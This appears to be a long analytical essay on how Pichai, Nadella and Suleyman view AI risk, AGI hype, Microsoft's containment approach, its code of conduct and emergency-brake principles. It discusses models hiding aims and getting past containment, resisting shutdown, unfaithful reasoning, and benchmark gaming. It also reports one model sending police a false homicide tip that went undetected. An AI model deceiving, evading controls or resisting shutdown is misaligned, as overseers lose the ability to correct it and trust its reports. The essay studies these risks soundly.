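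The figures mostly support Meyer. The climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. That year was also the first in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, the limit countries had agreed in Paris to try to keep to. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Visible danger did lead governments to sign agreements, but these have not yet produced enough action.

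There is also some evidence for Pichai's view. Solar power became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, partly because governments had subsidized it, and the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is less than most forecasts before the Paris Agreement. People are responding slowly, but even a slow response to climate change helps a great deal because every tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces the harm, but it would help much less against a single event that ended human control.

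Pandemics are the closest match to a sudden catastrophe. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed nearly 800 people and led governments to strengthen the International Health Regulations in 2005. In September 2019 an international panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not ready. Covid-19 appeared about three months later. Countries have reported more than 7 million deaths from it, and the World Health Organization estimated the true toll for 2020 and 2021 alone at almost 15 million.

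Once the pandemic had started, people responded quickly. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine that December. Pichai has this sort of response in mind when he talks about humanity rising to meet the moment. But even after all those deaths, governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left one of the hardest parts, the sharing of virus samples and vaccines, for later negotiation. People had seen the danger in advance and largely failed to prepare. They did their best work only after the disaster had arrived, which would be too late if the disaster were extinction.

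The precedents show that people can correct course, but that a large danger is not enough to make them do it. Correction went best where the remedy was known and affordable, and where the people who had to act lost little by acting. AI shares one advantage with CFCs: few companies make frontier models and the chips they need, so governments could regulate those companies without supervising everybody else. But AI looks more like climate change in that acting would be expensive and no remedy is proven, and it is developing faster than climate change did.

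History is also a biased guide here. If people had failed to correct a danger and it had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to read about it. The record therefore contains only extinction threats that humanity survived, including any it survived by luck.

### What Pichai has said since

Since June 2025 Pichai has continued to express faith in people, but he has mostly talked about milder risks. In late 2025 he said that AI had extraordinary potential benefits and that "we will have to work through societal disruption", according to Burleigh (2025), who also reported his view that AI could affect every job, including his own. Asked in a BBC interview what would happen to Google if the boom in AI investment collapsed, he said that no company would be immune. He was talking about a financial bubble, but Inside Telecom's *Google CEO Believes ‘Nobody Is Safe’ from AI Doom Theory, Tells BBC*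 presented his answer as a warning about AI and humanity.

In February 2026 Pichai told world leaders at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that a good outcome was "neither guaranteed nor automatic" and that governments had a vital role in "addressing key risks" (Pichai 2026, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*). He ended by saying that people had the capability to do the work and that he believed the leaders also had the will. This sounds like his answer to Fridman, but the work was now to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries and help workers adapt, and he did not mention catastrophe. One wouldn't expect him to at the opening ceremony of a summit where he was also promoting a $15 billion investment in India, so the omission doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

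Pichai was still optimistic that April, "not because I believe in technology, but because I believe in people", as quoted in Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026). The problems he discussed were again lost jobs and people left behind. He also said that America must lead in AI, which fits poorly with an argument that relies on countries working together.

The *Hard Fork* interview of May 2026 came closest to the original argument. Pichai said anxiety about AI was healthy because citizens in a democracy have to be engaged and make their preferences known: "That's what causes action in society." This claim is more modest than the one he made to Fridman. He described how public concern about a fast-moving technology, especially about jobs, leads to a political response, but he did not say that the response would be enough or that greater danger would make people safer. When he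 rejected "overly deterministic dire scenarios", he was talking about employment, not extinction.

The hosts then asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and whether Google had a plan for it. Pichai said that the industry wasn't there yet. He said that responsible labs approaching that point would consult people outside their companies, and that "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI", apparently meaning a race in which no lab can be careful without falling behind. He also thought that the balance between innovation and government oversight might shift as the technology advanced. His answer was more practical than a general faith in humanity, because he identified who would have to act and what they would have to avoid. But he didn't say what would trigger the consultation, or what Google would do if a competitor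 refused to take part.

He may not have long to work it out. In June 2025 he expected AGI slightly after 2030. In May 2026 he was unsure whether it was three to five years away or five to ten, but he leaned towards the nearer dates because of recent progress. Even ten years is less time than governments took to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

Pichai has therefore kept the hopeful part of his argument but stopped repeating that the underlying risk may be "pretty high", so listeners can't tell how much correction he thinks is necessary. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported that public alarm was growing by September 2026, which made that autumn an early test of whether alarm leads to action.

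## The case that AGI talk is hype

Pichai has been willing to guess when AGI will arrive, but Nadella has questioned whether the word is worth using. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when a company claims to have reached AGI, it is "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%", according to Patel's published transcript, *Satya Nadella*.

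This complaint can make the risks of AI seem remote. If AGI is only a marketing term, people seem to have little reason to worry about it going wrong.

### Benchmarks and how companies game them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to score AI models. Scores can rise without the models becoming more useful. If the questions are on the internet, a model may have seen the answers in training. Developers can also train a model for a specific test, or try many versions and publish only the best score. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data, wrote more than a thousand new questions in the style of a popular school arithmetic benchmark. Several models did noticeably worse on the new questions, though the best models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

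A company that announces AGI has even more freedom than one that reports a test score, because there is no standard test for AGI. The company can choose its own criteria and judge for itself whether it has met them.

Nadella also doubted that anyone could devise a fair test of AGI. Patel asked him whether AI would ever do everything a person can do on a computer, and he answered that "cognitive labor is not a static thing". If an AI agent sorted his email, he said, he would have the new job of reviewing the drafts it picked out for him, and if AI learned to do that too, there would be a third job. Patel replied that horses are still useful on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella said that people have valued this narrow kind of mental work for only about 200 years and could learn to value other things. This may be true, but it concerns how people will earn a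 living and doesn't show that AI will be unable to do the new jobs too.

### What 10% growth would mean

An economy growing 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, while one growing 2% takes 35. After 35 years, the faster economy would be about 28 times its original size. Patel put the world economy at roughly $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion in the first year.

Nadella was loose with his figures. He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world, a rate that would double an economy in about 14 years. He said that rich countries' 2% growth comes to zero after inflation, but the usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation. He wanted growth like that of the Industrial Revolution, but Britain's economy grew by only about 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, so a technology as important as the steam engine would fail his test.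 China averaged about 10% for three decades after 1978, but it was catching up with technology that richer countries already had.

Still, the test has a major advantage over a benchmark because a company can't raise world output by training a model on benchmark questions. It also measures whether people are getting much use out of AI. Nadella expected the industries that use AI to benefit most, rather than the technology companies that sell it. Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion instead of $800 billion if 10% growth was really possible. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that a company can go badly wrong by getting excited about supply alone.

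### Why the danger may not be distant

Someone who calls AGI talk hype may be making any of three claims:

- AGI has no agreed definition.
- Current AI systems fall short of it.
- The danger is therefore distant.

Even if AGI is vaguely defined and current systems fall short of it, the danger from AI isn't necessarily distant, though people often draw that conclusion. Economists disagree about how to define a recession, but people still lose their jobs during one. The shortfall in ability is more relevant than the vague definition, but it makes the danger distant only if AGI is a long way off and nothing short of it is dangerous.

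A model can be dangerous even if it is skilled in only one field. One that can't plan a holiday or drive a car might still find the software flaw that lets an attacker shut down a hospital's computers. Nadella gave a milder example in November 2026, when he warned that outages would become more likely because AI is finding so many bugs (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella at DealBook*).

The inference is stronger for loss of control. A system that makes silly mistakes would struggle to outwit everyone trying to stop it, so the gaps in its abilities offer some protection. But this protection depends on the system lacking the skills it would need, and it lasts only until developers close the gaps, which they are working hard to do.

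Nadella proposed his growth test as a check on hype, not as a warning of danger. Economic growth is a worse guide to danger than an AI's abilities are, because it responds so late. The first public power stations opened in 1882, but American factories got most of the productivity gains in the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned the buildings around electric motors. Nadella expects something similar with AI, and told Patel that companies would find it a "real challenge" to change the way they work. A criminal with a good hacking tool doesn't have this problem, and neither does a laboratory that uses its own AI to build better AI. Dangerous systems could therefore exist for years before growth came anywhere near 10%.

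Nadella thought legal liability would delay the worst dangers. An "AI takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that people lose control of it, "may be a real problem", he said, but the courts would become a problem first. He argued that no society would let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that", so nobody could deploy a powerful system until a human accepted liability for it. Patel objected that one country might have more permissive laws than the rest. Nadella replied that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states.

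This is a better argument than the one from hype because it identifies something that could hold dangerous systems back. But liability mainly restrains companies that sell AI to customers. It does less to restrain a lab that is still testing a model, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that models can do damage at that stage. Courts also usually act after the harm, which is too late for an irreversible catastrophe.

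Nadella also wanted technical safeguards. He suggested keeping AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment they can't leave. When Patel pointed out that models were already searching the web, Nadella said developers could still control where a model's code runs.

### The charge of hype in 2026

Some of the AI results of 2026 clearly aren't benchmark hacking, because the models solved problems whose answers nobody knew, so they couldn't have memorized them. In May an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported that month. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof,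 certified it as correct the next day.

AI companies still choose which successes to announce, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work. The proofs therefore don't show that AI can run a business or look after a patient, though the abilities they demonstrate were not a product of how the AI was tested.

Growth, however, is far below Nadella's figure. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year. At that rate, it would take about 21 years to double. By his test, the AI industry still hasn't delivered what it promised.

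Both findings can be right, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP. Even for ordinary work, weak models no longer seem to be the main reason for low growth. Constantin (2026) reports in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that Nadella wrote in a December 6, 2026 essay that today's AI is already capable enough for much everyday office work. He advised companies to ask how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model. If he is right, much of the delay in growth comes from costs and from how slowly companies change, and judging AI by its effect on growth would badly underestimate what it can do.

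### "Artificial jagged intelligence"

Pichai made a gentler version of the complaint to Lex Fridman in June 2025. He said AI was in a phase of "artificial jagged intelligence", or AJI, in which a model can do something very impressive and then fail at something trivial, such as counting the letters in a word. He thought the researcher Andrej Karpathy might have coined the term.

But Pichai also told Fridman that the exact definition of AGI hardly mattered, because progress by 2030 would be dramatic in any case and society would have to deal with its bad effects as well as its good ones. Jaggedness can even make AI more dangerous. People may see a model fail at a simple task and assume it can't do difficult ones, or see it do difficult ones and trust it with a simple task that it gets wrong.

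Hassabis has also complained about hype. In September 2025 he said it was "nonsense" for competitors to describe their models as having PhD-level intelligence, because the same models still made elementary mistakes. But he thought AGI might be only five to ten years away. His complaint was accurate at the time, but it would have been a poor reason to worry less about AGI.

Other leaders object to the way people talk about AGI. Huang dismisses the idea of a "God AI". Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). He was announcing a new team to build superintelligence, a word that Goldman and Kahn considered "better marketing than science" for now. He also told them that Microsoft should go "as fast as possible within the constraints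 of making sure it doesn't harm us", which is hard to distinguish from a race except for the promise to be careful.

### What an AGI declaration would have cost Microsoft

When Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, Microsoft had a contract under which such a declaration could have hurt it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had achieved it, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

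The charter's definition was a poor basis for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could measure whether a system met it before companies had put the system to work, or if they held back for legal or ethical reasons. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI's systems also had to be able to generate the maximum profits that its early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition therefore gave Microsoft a good deal of protection against an early declaration of AGI.

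Goldman and Kahn report that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI in its own research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms on October 28, 2025. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, until 2032. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, although limits on computing power would apply if it used OpenAI's technology to reach AGI first. Microsoft formed its superintelligence team nine days later.

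A declaration of AGI still mattered under the new terms because, once the panel verified it, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though those rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway. Another revision on April 27, 2026 removed the link between AGI and revenue sharing. Microsoft said OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

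In February 2025 Nadella had a financial reason to doubt declarations of AGI, especially OpenAI's own, though it may have been weaker than it looks. The $100 billion condition made a declaration unlikely for years, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology until 2030 whether or not anyone called it AGI. The source's claim is hard to reconcile with other accounts of the clause, and the companies never published the full contract.

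Nadella's earlier statements don't settle whether the contract influenced him. In an email from before the 2019 investment, quoted by TechCentral.ie, he said he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, even though Elon Musk was telling people that a big AGI breakthrough was close. But in a 2017 book, also written before he had a contract to protect, he said that people might be "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limit.

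Nadella's later remarks are more informative. In July 2026, three months after the revenue link ended, he was still saying that AI must raise GDP or the boom would end badly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). If he had adopted the growth test only to protect Microsoft's rights, he could have dropped it by then. But he has another commercial reason to keep it, because passing the test depends on businesses everywhere using more AI, which Microsoft sells.

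### From hype to fear of a single firm

In 2025 Nadella didn't expect one AI company to dominate the others. "I just don't see it," he told Patel. He argued that corporate customers insist on having several suppliers, that free open-source models would keep the commercial ones in check, and that governments would intervene if AI became as powerful as people said. Patel pressed him that November on what would happen if one company's model learned every job in the economy and pooled the lessons. Nadella accepted that such a model would win outright, but said that in practice several models were competing. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* treats the exchange as an admission of disbelief in AGI, but Nadella was doubting that there would be a single winner.

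By June 2026 Nadella was less relaxed. In an essay on his personal blog, reproduced in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), he argued that "a frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". He feared that a few AI models would absorb what companies in every industry know and take most of the profit. He compared this to the first phase of globalization, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions although "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface" (The American Bazaar, *Satya Nadella warns of few AI giants destroying entire industries*, 2026).

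The comparison undermines his own test. If GDP could look fine while whole regions lost their industries, 10% growth wouldn't show that AI was going well. Growth could also be very fast if a single company did most of the world's work, which is the outcome he was warning against.

Nadella's remedy was for each organization to build a "learning loop" from its own data and to use a range of models at different prices. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* points out that Microsoft had just released a set of low-cost models for customers worried about their AI bills. His remedy would therefore benefit Microsoft, though his concern may be sincere.

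In November Nadella went further. He told reporters at a Microsoft conference that he was "AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI will change everything), at least about the economy. An AI model could become a healthcare company or a bank, he said, and "It can take over the government." If only one firm was left, "then it's over". Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes The Verge's report, shows that the conversation began with questions about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's. But some of his worry predated that competition. He had told Patel in 2025 that a democracy can't remain stable if capital earns a return and labour doesn't.

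Nadella had also become comfortable with the word "superintelligence". In September 2026 he said that any superintelligence must stay under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). In an interview published on October 21, he was asked about the US administration's later use of the word for all AI. He said that the president had "named it" and that it was "as good a name as anything" (Quasim, 2026, *Microsoft CEO defends 'superintelligence' term, warns of AI security risks*). He was defending the government's label, which isn't evidence that he thought AI had surpassed people.

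In the same interview, he said that making models larger had worked far better than he had imagined in 2018, but that "alignment seems elusive". He compared AI models to employees who have access to a company's secrets and could misuse it, and wanted companies to put controls outside the model as well as inside it. That month he also told the podcast 20VC that he had been wrong to expect alignment to come with scale. By November he was saying of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt". He did not make that warning depend on anyone declaring AGI or on growth reaching 10%.

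## Containment and humanist superintelligence at Microsoft

Nadella had expected alignment to improve as models grew, but Suleyman had argued for years that people shouldn't depend on it. He puts more trust in *containment*, which means limiting what a technology can do and keeping the power to stop it, whatever its aims. He made the case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar while running the AI start-up Inflection. He joined Microsoft in March 2024.

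### *The Coming Wave*

The wave in Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* is AI together with synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He uses "containment" to cover technical controls, such as locking a system inside a secure computer, as well as the habits of the people who build a technology and the laws and treaties that govern it. Civil aviation is an example of containment in this sense. Aircraft have backup systems, pilots report their own mistakes, and regulators can ground a model that keeps crashing.

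Suleyman finds few encouraging precedents for containment in history, and he called his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible". He argues that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and then have effects their inventors didn't foresee. Ottoman rulers held back printing in Arabic script for more than two centuries, and Japan shut out most foreign technology for about as long, but both eventually gave way. Nuclear weapons are the main partial exception, since only nine countries have them. But building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industry, whereas anyone can copy software.

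A later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible" because he finds the alternatives unacceptable. If AI and engineered organisms spread without limits, he thinks somebody will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe. A government could try to prevent this by watching everyone all the time, but that would be another kind of disaster. Giving up new technology would leave societies unable to support ageing populations or deal with climate change.

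This shows that people need containment, but not that it is possible. Suleyman more or less admits this, and describes the safe route as a narrow path that people will have to keep finding. He is therefore less hopeful than Pichai, who expects the danger itself to make people respond. Suleyman thinks people have usually failed to contain technology and must not fail this time.

The book ends with ten steps. Suleyman wanted an Apollo programme for technical safety, with frontier companies spending at least a fifth of their research budgets on it and outside auditors checking the results. To gain time, governments would use choke points such as the handful of companies that make the most advanced chips. He asked critics of AI to help build it and companies to tie profit to a social purpose. He also called for governments with enough expertise to license powerful systems, for treaties, for engineers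 who admit failures, and for popular movements. The tenth step is to do all of this together, because he thought no single measure would be enough.

A company can decide how much to spend on safety, though it can't sign a treaty or start a popular movement. Outsiders could easily check that spending if companies published the figure.

### The 2025 essay

On November 6, 2025, just after a revised agreement with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI alone, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the team's goal as "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that always serves people. He wanted systems that address particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific", and he contrasted them with an unlimited system that acts largely on its own.

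He thought an unlimited superintelligence would keep improving itself until it far surpassed people at everything. He wrote that it would be more valuable than anything people have known, but that nobody he had met in AI development, safety research or policy could give a reassuring explanation of how to keep it safe. People would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. On the *Silicon Valley Girl* podcast that month, he called this kind of superintelligence an "anti-goal", something to steer away from.

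Suleyman's main example of the alternative is medicine. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO works through difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. Suleyman reports that it diagnosed 85% of them correctly, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order more expensive tests. In the underlying study, which Microsoft researchers released in June 2025, 20% was the average of 21 doctors, not a ceiling, and they had to work without the colleagues, reference books and AI that a hospital doctor would have. The result is still impressive, but the gap is probably much smaller in practice.

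On energy, he predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to design batteries, manage electricity grids and perhaps make fusion work. He also cites an estimate that electricity consumption will rise 34% through 2050, partly because of data centres, so AI would also add to the demand for power.

A system that diagnoses far better than doctors but can do nothing else isn't a superintelligence in the usual sense. Chess programs have been better than the world champion for decades, and nobody calls them superintelligent. If Suleyman wants only a collection of specialized systems, he is proposing to do without superintelligence, which may be wise but doesn't match the name. His third example, an AI companion for everyone that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported, doesn't fit the limit because it would need to know something about nearly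 everything.

Suleyman also promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). He told Albergotti that accelerating no matter what "would just be a crazy suicide mission". But in the essay he expected his approach to bring "almost all the benefits of AI", so he evidently thought Microsoft would give up little. He also told Business Insider that Microsoft had to train state-of-the-art frontier models "of all scales", as quoted in *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). A company can't match its best competitors at everything and also hold back. Suleyman offered to limit the breadth and autonomy of Microsoft's systems, but he didn't say by how much.

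### Why containment would come before alignment

In the essay, containing a system means securing and controlling it, and aligning it means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. Suleyman asked how anyone would contain a system that keeps getting smarter, "let alone" align it, which suggests he considers alignment the harder task. In a post on X early in 2026, he argued that containment has to come first because people can't steer something they can't control, and that alignment without containment amounts to asking nicely.

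The argument is that containment lets people survive a mistake about alignment. Developers who trust a model with hidden bad aims may not get a second chance unless they have contained it, so that they can discover the problem, switch the model off and try again.

Using both alignment and containment is safer than relying on one, but they may fail together. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned, and containment fails in a fifth of those cases. The risk of a misaligned model escaping is then 4%. But a model clever enough to hide its aims is probably also good at getting past controls. If containment instead fails in half of those cases, the risk is 10%.

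Useful systems are also hard to contain completely. A medical system can't hurt or cure anyone if nobody acts on its advice. Once doctors do act on it, they are trusting the system's aims to some extent, however secure the computer is. Containment can therefore come first while researchers study a new model, but it can't replace alignment once people use the model.

Suleyman seems to agree. His shorter statement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), describes humanist superintelligence as both controllable and aligned. On November 30, 2026, he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (quoted in The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). That makes alignment a condition for building a system, rather than something to work on once the system is safely contained. The two statements are compatible if Microsoft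 proceeds in stages, containing each model while checking its alignment and building a stronger one only if it passes. But a check on one model is only indirect evidence about the next, which nobody can test until it exists.

Suleyman's preference for control also explains his quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, which sets out the values it should have and leaves open whether it might be conscious. In September 2026 Suleyman said that this training could make AI impossible to control and insisted that "AIs are not conscious" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He presumably worries that a model that has learned to think of itself as having interests may resist a shutdown to protect them. But a perfectly obedient model with no values of its own would also serve a criminal who gained control of it. Microsoft tries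 to prevent this with prohibitions that no customer can remove, which are part of the rules it published for its own models that same week.

### Whether the limits would hold

Great ability doesn't by itself make a system uncontrollable. A chess program can beat anyone, but it can only choose moves. Mathematicians can accept an AI system's proof without trusting the system if a separate program can check every step. People can safely use a system far more capable than they are if its actions are very restricted or if they have an independent way to check its work.

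Neither protection is available for many of the most valuable tasks. No program can certify that a new drug is safe or that a plan for reorganizing a power grid has no hidden flaw. If a plan is too complicated for anyone to follow, a person's approval is not a real check on it. The system would also need access to laboratories, money or other computers to carry out its plans, and it would be better than its guards at finding weaknesses in its containment.

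Suleyman doesn't claim to have solved this. In the essay, he invited anyone who found his worries overly dramatic to send him a rebuttal. He proposes to avoid building unlimited systems and, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, to halt work on any system that might go rogue. He therefore accepts the worry about unlimited systems, and his position depends on Microsoft being able to keep its own systems limited.

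MAI-DxO shows how difficult that may be. In the 2025 study it got its best results by directing o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that could also write software or discuss contract law. Only the instructions around o3 made the system medical. Some systems really are narrow, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which can't hold a conversation. But a medical system meant to question patients, read research and plan treatment needs much of the general ability that Suleyman hopes to avoid.

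Even a system that stays within medicine could be dangerous, since knowledge that helps cure an infection can also help someone cause one. Suleyman's claim that limited systems pose "less severe" problems of alignment and containment is reasonable, but it is much weaker than his description elsewhere in the essay of an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box".

Microsoft's restraint would also do little if its rivals didn't follow. Suppose Microsoft and four other companies each have an independent 4% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one loses control is about 18%. If Microsoft contained its own system perfectly and the other four changed nothing, the chance would still be about 15%. The others might also take more risks to exploit their lead.

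Suleyman accepts this objection. He wrote in 2025 that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and called this a "collective action problem" that companies and governments would have to solve together. His own contribution at that stage was to be open about Microsoft's aims. By September 2026 he had gone further, saying "now's the time" for the top labs to coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). That would help with the worst feature of a race, that each company has to guess how far ahead the others are, but it wouldn't slow anyone down unless the companies also agreed on what to do with the information.

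### The team and its models

Karén Simonyan became the superintelligence team's chief scientist. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient at the frontier. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race, and Microsoft's releases since then fit that description.

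At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft announced seven models, including MAI-Code-1, for programming, and MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers). According to TechRadar, Suleyman said Microsoft had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "clean and commercially licensed data", and he described the philosophy behind the work as AI that "places humanity first". The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises image, voice and transcription models.

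The transcription model is limited to one field in the way Suleyman described, but Microsoft sells MAI-Thinking-1 more broadly, for "the complex problems that matter most". Programming also isn't a very safe field to specialize in, because people write AI systems in code, and a model that becomes extremely good at programming could help build its successor.

None of these models is close to superintelligence. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as "competitive" and sells it at a mid-range price. Because Microsoft is still behind, its promise to give up capability for control has required little sacrifice so far. The promise will mean more if Microsoft catches up and then has to decide whether to hold back a model that would outsell OpenAI's.

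### The code of conduct

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models and gave the public six weeks to comment. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The draft turns Suleyman's general idea into rules for how a model should behave.

*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes prohibitions that neither customers nor users can override. Models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, make malicious deepfakes, or use deception to escape human oversight. They must not resist when authorized people correct them or shut them down. They must keep their reasoning visible and not expand the goals they were given. If a model passes work to other AI systems, those systems must observe limits at least as strict and obey an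 order to stop.

Below these prohibitions is a chain of command, which Hennis (2026) explains from a business customer's point of view in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. The code comes first, then the policies of the company that deploys the model, then the user's preferences. Instructions that a model finds on a website or in a file have no authority by default. A model working on its own must stop at an agreed point and get new permission to continue.

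Some of these rules do reduce capability. A model must fail at its task if the only way to succeed would seriously violate the code. Having to keep its reasoning readable may make a model slower. If the ban on writing attack code is as broad as Gibson's summary suggests, it would also hinder security teams that attack their own systems to find weak points.

But most of the rules rely on the model to follow them. A model that never resists a shutdown, even when it could, is aligned. Containment in Suleyman's sense has to work whatever the model's aims are, so it can't depend on the model agreeing to be contained. By his own comparison, the code mostly amounts to asking nicely. The code may still be good, and Microsoft could combine it with controls that don't require the model's cooperation.

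The code also had no effect on Microsoft's models when it appeared. Hennis points out that Microsoft was not yet using it in training, planned to revise it in late 2026, and intended it to guide development from 2027. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and says it doesn't guarantee how its models behave now.

It also doesn't apply to other companies' models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. This is understandable, since Microsoft doesn't control how OpenAI trains its models. But Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, so it would profit if its rival built the kind of less restricted superintelligence that Microsoft forbids itself to build.

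### Nadella's emergency brake

A month later, in a post on X on October 10, 2026, Nadella advised companies to assume that any advanced model they use "is compromised and contain it from the start", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). He wanted an authorized person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and compared this power to an emergency brake.

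He suggested treating models as possible insider threats, a comparison with employees that he repeated in his interview later that month. A model can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control without having any bad intentions. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, lists seven principles from the post. Besides the brake, Nadella wanted companies to do the following:

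- avoid depending on a single model for anything important, or letting a model check its own work
- keep records of what models do that nobody can alter
- test whole systems continually
- decide for themselves what a model may reach and do
- carry out audits that don't rely on the model under review
- tell the people affected when something goes wrong

This is closer to the containment of *The Coming Wave* than Microsoft's code is, because it puts the controls outside the model. Nadella gave a good reason to put them there. He called visible reasoning "non-negotiable" but said it wasn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model's written reasoning is faithful, and a readable account could still be false.

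A brake is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Deccan Chronicle connects the post with a series of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, including one in which an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Fortune reported in October 2026 that nobody detected and reported the tip for two months. A brake also can't undo what a model has already done, and managers may hesitate to stop a model that is running their payments or hospital wards. Following Nadella's advice not to depend on a single model would make that decision easier.

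The advice would also be good for Microsoft's business. Microsoft sells access to models from several developers, cloud services to run them on, and security software. A customer who trusts no single model has more reason to buy all of these. But the advice is sensible enough that a company with no commercial interest in it might well give it too.

The post covers what customers should do once they have a model, but not who decides whether a laboratory has enough control over a much stronger model to keep building it. In his essay, Suleyman asked how certain people could be that they wouldn't lose control "and who makes that assessment?", but he didn't answer the second question. For now Microsoft makes the assessment itself, under rules that include its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). It asked the public to comment on the code of conduct, but it will write the final version and judge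 whether its models comply.

Nadella's own advice is a reason to want something better. He told companies that a developer's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility, and that must include Microsoft's assurances about MAI models. The disclosure to third parties that Suleyman proposed in September would give outsiders some of the evidence they need to judge for themselves, but they would also need the power to make Microsoft stop if they found the evidence unconvincing.

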